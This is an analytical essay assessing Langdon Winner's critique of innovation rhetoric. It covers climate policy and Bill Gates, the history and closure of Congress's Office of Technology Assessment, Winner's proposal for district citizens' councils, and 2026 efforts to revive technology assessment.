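Winner supports his case with a remark by Jigar Shah, a solar entrepreneur who replied to Gates during the Paris climate talks in December 2015. Shah wrote that solar and wind were succeeding because banks had finally become comfortable financing them, not because of fundamental breakthroughs, and that "What we need is deployment." But in the same ImpactAlpha article, Shah applauded Gates and said that basic research, early commercialization and deployment were all needed. He also wrote that the Deep Decarbonization Pathways research project had already proved that existing technologies were "more than enough" to solve climate change. When he gave a date, he claimed only that the technologies needed to meet climate goals through 2030 were already known. Those goals fall well short of zero emissions. Advocates of deployment can also be too optimistic. Shah promoted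 a vision in which car sharing would be 75% cheaper than owning a car by 2020.

Solar power became cheap through both research and deployment. IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) traces the development of solar panels, wind turbines and lithium-ion batteries to the oil crisis of the 1970s, so the benefits of the early research took decades to arrive. It also says that costs fall fastest once customers are buying a product. IEA's *Despite headwinds, the markets for clean energy technologies and fuels are expanding* attributes the growth of clean energy mainly to policy, and the fall in solar costs to mass manufacturing of modular units. About 80% of solar and wind generation now costs less than coal or gas, according to IEA's *Deployment of clean energy technologies, materials and fuels*. That comparison uses average costs over a plant's lifetime, which exclude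 much of the expense of supplying power on dark, windless days.

Batteries are an even better test, because Gates said in 2010 that relying fully on sun and wind would take "an incredible miracle battery". At the time, all the world's batteries could store less than ten minutes of the electricity the world used. Public laboratories did much of the early work on lithium-ion batteries. Later, governments that wanted electric cars on the road created a market for them, and manufacturers responded with better designs. Battery prices have fallen by 75% since 2015. Much of the progress Gates hoped for thus came from improving a product that was already on sale.

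Winner contrasts innovation with deployment too sharply, since deployment is one of the main ways in which technology improves. A country can also do both, as in the 1970s, when the oil crisis led to both the 55 mph limit and research on solar power. The limit saved a little fuel immediately, while the research did little for years and then helped to transform electricity supply. A critic in 1980 might have dismissed that research as procrastovation, but the word fits only when people pursue research *instead of* a remedy they could have adopted.

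### What causes the delay

The IEA tracks 640 energy technologies, about 115 of which are commercially available but not yet in real use. Almost 80 of these reached the market more than five years ago. According to the IEA, polluters have few incentives to pay for carbon capture, electricity regulators favour older equipment to avoid risks to the grid, and landlords and tenants have conflicting reasons to save energy in buildings. These explanations for the backlog have little to do with faith in future inventions.

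Carbon taxes face open political opposition. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon charge in 2016 and again in 2018, the second time after a campaign funded largely by oil companies. France abandoned a planned fuel tax increase in December 2018 after the "yellow vest" protests. These voters and protesters objected to the cost or to who would bear it, and would probably have objected even if Gates had never given his talk.

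Australia is a better example for Winner than Gates is. It repealed its carbon tax in 2014, after a campaign about household bills. In 2021 its government published a net-zero plan under the slogan "technology not taxes", in which it expected 15% of the cuts to come from "further technology breakthroughs". Ministers were using hypothetical inventions to justify not taxing carbon, which is what Winner describes. But the promise of technology helped to excuse the delay without causing it, since Australia had repealed the tax seven years earlier for other reasons.

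Experiments on whether such promises weaken support for action have had mixed results. In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (2017), Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found that Americans who read about removing carbon dioxide from the air saw climate change as less of a threat, which lowered their support for cutting emissions. Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) found no such effect in Germany, where people who were told about cooling the planet with reflective particles bought more carbon offsets. Neither experiment tested Gates's promise of cheaper clean energy. Gates acknowledged the worry in 2010, saying that some people opposed research on artificial cooling because it "might make you lazy", like an overeater who counts on heart surgery.

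Prices seem to matter more than beliefs about innovation. The energy crisis of 2026 made fossil fuels costly and unreliable, and Evans (2026) summarizes the IEA's latest outlook in the Carbon Brief headline *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*. This weakens Winner's diagnosis but supports his remedy, because a carbon tax also raises the price of fossil fuels.

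Gates draws a different lesson from the importance of price. According to Semafor, he tracks the "green premium", the extra cost of a low-carbon product, which few customers will pay. In Stanford's *Bill Gates lecture launches new Big Ideas series*, he says that many people who care about the climate want someone else to pay the bill, and that countries will not act together until innovation lowers the cost "very, very dramatically". On this view, research reduces the political will a solution requires. Winner hopes for wider public deliberation but offers no other plan for getting a carbon tax past hostile voters.

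### Inventions for poor countries

Gates has since moved further from Winner's priorities. In October 2025, he argued in *A new approach for the world's climate strategy* that climate strategy should focus on human welfare even more than on temperatures or emissions. Trellis reports that he accepts short-term increases in emissions where developing countries need affordable energy, and that he wants more innovation to help people adapt to a warmer climate. Critics accused him of going soft. In *Bill Gates got climate communication right*, Abramson (2025), a dean at Columbia University, defended him, arguing that fear had stopped persuading people. Gates held the same position in November 2026, when *Bill Gates Tinjau Ulang Strategi Iklim, Desak Negara Kaya Buka Akses Energi* (Diniar, 2026) reported that he was urging rich countries to open up access to energy for developing ones.

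Winner would ask who decided what the poor need. He complains that students who take solar cookers to Africa choose the device before they know the people, and so ignore what those people already know. The same criticism applies to any donor who starts from a technology, though it applies less to Gates's emphasis on cheap energy than to solar cookers, because households can use electricity for whatever they want.

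The complaint is also hard to reconcile with Winner's view that designers should spend months listening before they act in a poor country. In 2015 he called for stiff carbon taxes "worldwide" and said nothing about consulting the people who would pay them. By Gates's figures, an American was responsible for about 20 tons of carbon dioxide a year and a person in a poor country for less than one. Winner could avoid the conflict by asking rich countries to tax carbon and slow their traffic first, which would cover most of the car and plane emissions he has in mind.

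## How innovation talk displaces the common good and democratic choice

Winner's alternative to procrastovation is for citizens to debate which technologies they want and then act on their decision. He thinks innovation talk discourages this by encouraging delay and, more fundamentally, by replacing the hope that technical change will serve everyone with the hope that clever people will succeed. It also lets those people choose the direction of change.

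### From progress to innovation

In the 2017 essay on Resilience, Winner contrasts innovation with progress, the older god term whose optimism it inherited. His early example of faith in progress is the philosopher René Descartes, who hoped knowledge of nature's forces would make people "lords and possessors of nature". Believers in progress expected science to keep advancing and to bring all humanity better food, health and mobility, along with moral and political improvement. Innovation, as people now use the word, usually promises something smaller, a product that is cheaper or more convenient than its rivals and helps the company that sells it beat the competition.

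Winner calls innovation the "jewel in the crown" of neoliberalism because it makes the rest of the ideology attractive. As he reconstructs the neoliberal reasoning, markets work better than governments because people who hope to profit will innovate, and the world improves little by little as their products succeed. On this view, society needs no shared project for the common good and can welcome the destruction of public institutions that once pursued one. Winner adds that outsourcing, weaker unions and student debt have closed the more conventional routes to a better life, so hopes for innovation are "all that's left".

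Winner's contrast between progress and innovation is too sharp, because he compares the ideals of progress with the commercial practice of innovation. Advocates of innovation often promise benefits for all, and Winner himself quotes Gates's hope to "eventually provide everyone with reliable, affordable energy". Innovation is not exclusively neoliberal either, since governments spent public money to promote it. Winner's point about who decides is stronger, because a company may sincerely want to serve everyone and still choose by itself what to build.

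### The Office of Technology Assessment

By the late 1960s, Americans were worried about automation, computers and privacy, nuclear power and pollution. In 1969, at Congress's request, the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Engineering each published a report on how to study the effects of new technologies before they spread. People called this "technology assessment", and it led to the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972.

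Winner told this history again when he accepted the John D. Bernal Prize of the Society for Social Studies of Science. He recorded the speech in July 2020 and published it as Winner (2021), *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*. In it he calls the congressman behind the project "Eugene Deddario", though his 2017 essay correctly has Emilio Daddario. He also says that the House of Representatives created the office, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Congress as a whole did so through the Technology Assessment Act.

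A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the OTA. Committee chairs could request a study, and staff then worked with outside experts to describe the likely effects of a technology and the options for dealing with it. The reports did not recommend which option Congress should choose. The office produced about 750 assessments, papers and other documents, and its annual budget grew from $2 million to $21.3 million.

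Winner regards the OTA as a logical extension of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s. Its founders described a narrower aim of strengthening Congress against the president, which did not require any role for ordinary citizens. Representative Chuck Mosher, a Republican, told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

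Winner concedes that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) never gave non-experts a role. He calls its approach "technocratic" and says that proposals to include them made little progress. At the meetings he attended, researchers sat around an inner rectangle of tables while people from business watched from an outer one. As he remembers it, the observers approved of technology assessment as long as Congress did not interfere with profitable plans.

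According to the Congressional Research Service, a former OTA employee called the charge that citizens had no part "outrageous". But another, Fred Wood, explained that participation meant "representatives of organized stakeholder groups", which does not answer Winner's complaint. Richard Sclove made the same complaint in a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. He is not independent of Winner, however, since he founded the Loka Institute, a small group promoting citizen participation to which Winner belonged.

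Winner also says that the OTA was "never especially consequential", which may concede too much. In his New York Times article *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, Warren E. Leary (1995) credited the OTA with influence in many of the great scientific debates in Congress.

### Did innovation talk close it?

Winner blames the OTA's closure on neoliberalism. Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, and he says of the new speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, that ending the OTA's funding was "literally one of his very first steps". But the decisive votes came the following summer, and Republicans were divided. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that the House had voted to move the OTA's work to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million. The Senate rejected an attempt to save the office, 54 to 45, and negotiators from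 the two houses then agreed to abolish it. It closed on 29 September 1995. The day before, Amo Houghton, the Republican who had proposed the transfer, praised its staff in a tribute, *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995).

The main argument for closing the OTA was duplication. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, said that it had "done a good job" but that other agencies could do the same work. Critics also complained that its reports arrived after Congress had made its decisions. Some accused the office of liberal bias, especially over its criticism of President Reagan's missile defence plan. A more recent explanation, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), is that too few members of Congress ever used the office.

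These arguments do not include the claim that technology assessment held back innovation. The dates do not suggest that innovation talk was the cause either. President Nixon took up the idea of the innovator in 1972, the year Congress created the OTA, and for two decades the government both promoted innovation and assessed technology. Then, in 1995, control of Congress changed parties. Winner's wording in the speech allows for this. He says the cult of innovation has "promoted, praised and justified" the growth of inequality and corporate power, and people can justify a change they did not cause.

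Winner has better evidence from another dispute, in which people did use innovation as an argument against public deliberation. In *Technological Euphoria and Contemporary Citizenship* (Winner, 2005), he recalls asking during the 1980s and 1990s for a broad public debate about computer networks. Enthusiasts told him, in his paraphrase, "Let innovators innovate and entrepreneurs work their wonders." Congress then passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which relaxed the rules on who could own communications companies, and Winner says that a few media giants soon dominated. But the companies that gained from the law would have wanted it even without the appeal to innovation.

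Winner also treats the OTA's closure as a forerunner of the American failure to handle Covid-19. This is unconvincing, since he himself says that President Trump refused to consider what public health experts proposed. Expert advice was already available, and the OTA would have advised Congress, not the president.

### Determinism, scholars and students

STS scholars thought they had defeated technological determinism by showing in detail how engineers, users, companies and governments influence the design of machines. In the 2017 essay, Winner argues that the theory has returned under the name "the innovation process". On this view, new technologies emerge from laboratories and companies through a dynamic of their own and then reshape society. The public is needed "as appreciative consumers" but has no part in deciding what gets made. Winner accuses his colleagues of adding "a pleasant descant"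 to the praise of innovation, because they describe the process in ever finer detail and seldom ask whether the public should direct it.

Much of what Winner describes is not determinism, which holds that technology follows an inner logic that nobody, including Silicon Valley, can steer. The people who told him to let innovators innovate thought that inventors and investors do make choices and that others should not interfere. That is a claim about who should have power, and a democrat can dispute it without any theory of technological change. Christensen's belief that disruption is inevitable comes closer to determinism.

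Winner says universities first set up STS programmes partly to give engineers a sense of ethics and public responsibility. He complains that visions of "excitement, wealth and glory" have largely replaced this aim, and recalls a student who announced in class that he wanted to be the world's first trillionaire. One student is little evidence of a trend, and engineering students have no doubt wanted to be rich for a long time. Scholars in and around the field, including Vinsel and Wisnioski, had also criticized innovation culture by then, and the field's society gave Winner a prize while he was making these complaints.

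Winner also objects that scholars warn too late. His example is Shoshana Zuboff, whose 2019 book on "surveillance capitalism" describes how digital platforms profit from personal data. He imagines her driving through Boston years earlier in a van with loudspeakers, urging people to organize. Yet before the platforms existed, participants at an OTA meeting he attended spent a day discussing whether ordinary people would control the data that governments and corporations held about them. Their discussion did not stop the platforms. An early warning achieves little unless somebody has both the power and a reason to act on it, which is a problem for technology assessment as well as for Zuboff.

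### A council in every district

At the end of the Bernal speech, Winner proposed that the Democratic Party revive the OTA and add a citizens' council in each of the 435 congressional districts. Ordinary people, perhaps selected at random, would do research and organize public debates about future technologies. In his 2005 essay, Winner had himself called this kind of public involvement a "political innovation".

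In *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization*, a commentary on the speech, Bennett (2021) traces the proposal to Sheldon Wolin, who taught Winner at Berkeley. Wolin used the term "fugitive democracy" for a vital, rebellious kind of self-government that official institutions tend to replace with hierarchy and expertise. Bennett sees the councils as an experiment in bringing that energy into a government office. But Wolin's idea is also a reason to doubt the councils, because a council with legal duties, a budget and expert advisers could easily become the kind of institution he distrusted.

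Bennett also notes that Winner attacked the technology assessment movement in 1972 as unable to deal with the deepest problems, and repeatedly mourned the OTA after it closed. The two positions are compatible if Winner values the office for what it might have become. He says its significance lay in the "horizons" for public engagement that it opened.

The councils would be a much larger undertaking than the OTA, which had a full-time staff of 143. Giving each council one paid organizer would take three times as many people. Finding members could also be hard. In 2005 Winner wrote that most American adults were evidently unavailable for the civic activities that communities used to depend on.

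Experience elsewhere suggests the members would cope with the subject matter. From 1987, Denmark's technology board held "consensus conferences", in which about 15 lay people studied a topic, questioned experts in public and wrote a report. Ireland and France later recruited larger assemblies by lot to consider matters well beyond technology.

It is less certain that governments will act on their recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended allowing abortion, and the government put the constitutional ban to a referendum, in which 66% voted to repeal it. In June 2020, a month before Winner recorded his speech, a French convention of 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change. One, similar to Winner's suggestion for American roads, was to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres per hour, but President Macron rejected it. The convention did not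 ask for a higher carbon tax, so deliberation doesn't necessarily lead to the policies Winner expects from it. His councils would have less influence than either assembly, since they would advise an office that could only advise Congress.

"Responsible innovation" programmes ask researchers to consider a project's social effects, and to consult the public, while the project can still be changed. In 2011 a British research council applied this approach to a plan to spray water from a hose held up by a balloon, to test equipment for cooling the planet. A review panel wanted more public consultation first, the council postponed the test, and the researchers cancelled it in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application. This is a counterexample to Winner's claim that innovation talk shuts out such questions, because the funder raised them in the name of innovation. But a public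 funder can impose conditions only on work it pays for, so a company using its own money could have gone ahead, subject only to the law.

Winner soon lost hope in his proposal. In a July 2021 postscript, he wrote that a revival of the democratic shaping of technology seemed "more remote than ever". He approved of President Biden's plans but thought that the Republican Party, including its "massive base of voters", had drifted into an "openly deranged zone", and he blamed much of this on social media. If he is right, the councils would have the same problem, since randomly selected members would include many of these voters.

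He offered another diagnosis that year in a lecture at the University of Washington. According to the announcement, Tech Policy Lab's *Technology Innovation and the Malaise of Democracy* (2021), decades of enthusiasm for digital devices have made society "largely passive" about how technology is shaped, even when the results damage privacy and concentrate wealth. The voters in his postscript are angry and mobilized, but people can be active in party politics and still passive about technology. The announcement also says that earlier technology assessment "encouraged popular participation". That is true of Denmark, but Winner had said in the Bernal speech that the OTA resisted such participation.

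### Whether social democracy would do better

Winner noticed that technology assessment had survived in several European countries after the United States abandoned it. He hypothesized that strong social democracies allow the civic engagement that assessment needs, whereas New Deal liberalism was too weak to support it.

Denmark is an awkward case for Winner. In 2017 he singled out its "highly ambitious" technology board as the most notable of the European bodies, but a government led by the Social Democrats had ended the board's state funding in 2012, and it had become an independent foundation. Denmark remained a social democracy, so something else must explain the decision. Still, one case cannot refute a general tendency, and the foundation continued to organize public deliberation. Britain is an exception of the opposite kind. Its Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology dates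 from 1989, when Margaret Thatcher was prime minister, and it still exists. A small advisory body is cheap to keep but easy to cut, because few voters would miss it, and this may matter more than a country's ideology.

Ron Eglash, a colleague of Winner's at Rensselaer, makes a broader objection in the next chapter of the 2018 workshop volume. He argues that socialist experiments "from the USSR to Venezuela" caused as much pollution and poverty as capitalism did. He blames systems designed to extract value from workers and nature, which both left and right have built. He cites the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in factories in Chicago and in communist Hungary and found low pay, danger and coercion in both.

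Eglash's alternative is "generative justice", in which the people who create value control how they produce it and share in the benefits. He gives the example of Iroquois farmers, who grew corn, beans and squash together so that the soil stayed fertile. Settlers who took over their land in 1804 reported 80 bushels an acre at first, but only 26 by 1845. He also describes a 1960s experiment at General Electric that let machinists run their own part of a factory. Output and quality rose sharply, but the company ended the experiment when the workers began to clash with management.

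The Soviet examples are weak evidence against Winner, who recommends social democracy and citizen participation, neither of which the USSR had. Eglash also gives no figures for his claim that the damage was equal. The General Electric case is more relevant because it suggests that people can influence technology where they work, without waiting for Congress, but can lose this influence as soon as the owners object. Winner's councils would not change that, because they would have no authority over an employer.

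### Technology assessment in 2026

Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. Instead it built up a substitute in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditing agency, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 the GAO set up a science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140, close to the size of the old OTA. The GAO's work complicates Winner's account of a total neoliberal victory, although its office was no more open to ordinary citizens than the OTA had been.

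Two proposals in 2026 would go further. In July, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) proposed a congressional science and technology adviser with a separate office. In late October, four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to rebuild the OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the new office would have to answer lawmakers' questions within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint that the OTA was slow. Its staff might include scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry. The bill specifies no funding, similar bills have failed before, and Congress had about two months left to pass it.

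The sponsors mainly argue that Congress needs independent advice on artificial intelligence and other new technologies. The Republican among them, Jay Obernolte, also said better advice would help lawmakers avoid "unnecessarily hindering innovation". On 19 November a coalition asked congressional leaders for $20 million to restart the OTA, in a letter that the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Letter* (2026). Its signatories include the heads of the Foundation for American Innovation and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, so some of the strongest support for technology assessment in 2026 comes from people whose job is to promote innovation.

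The letter includes only the part of Winner's proposal that he considered inadequate. It asks for Congress to have "its own independent experts" and does not mention citizens' councils. If Congress granted the $20 million and divided all of it among 435 councils, each would receive about $46,000, and nothing would be left for the experts.
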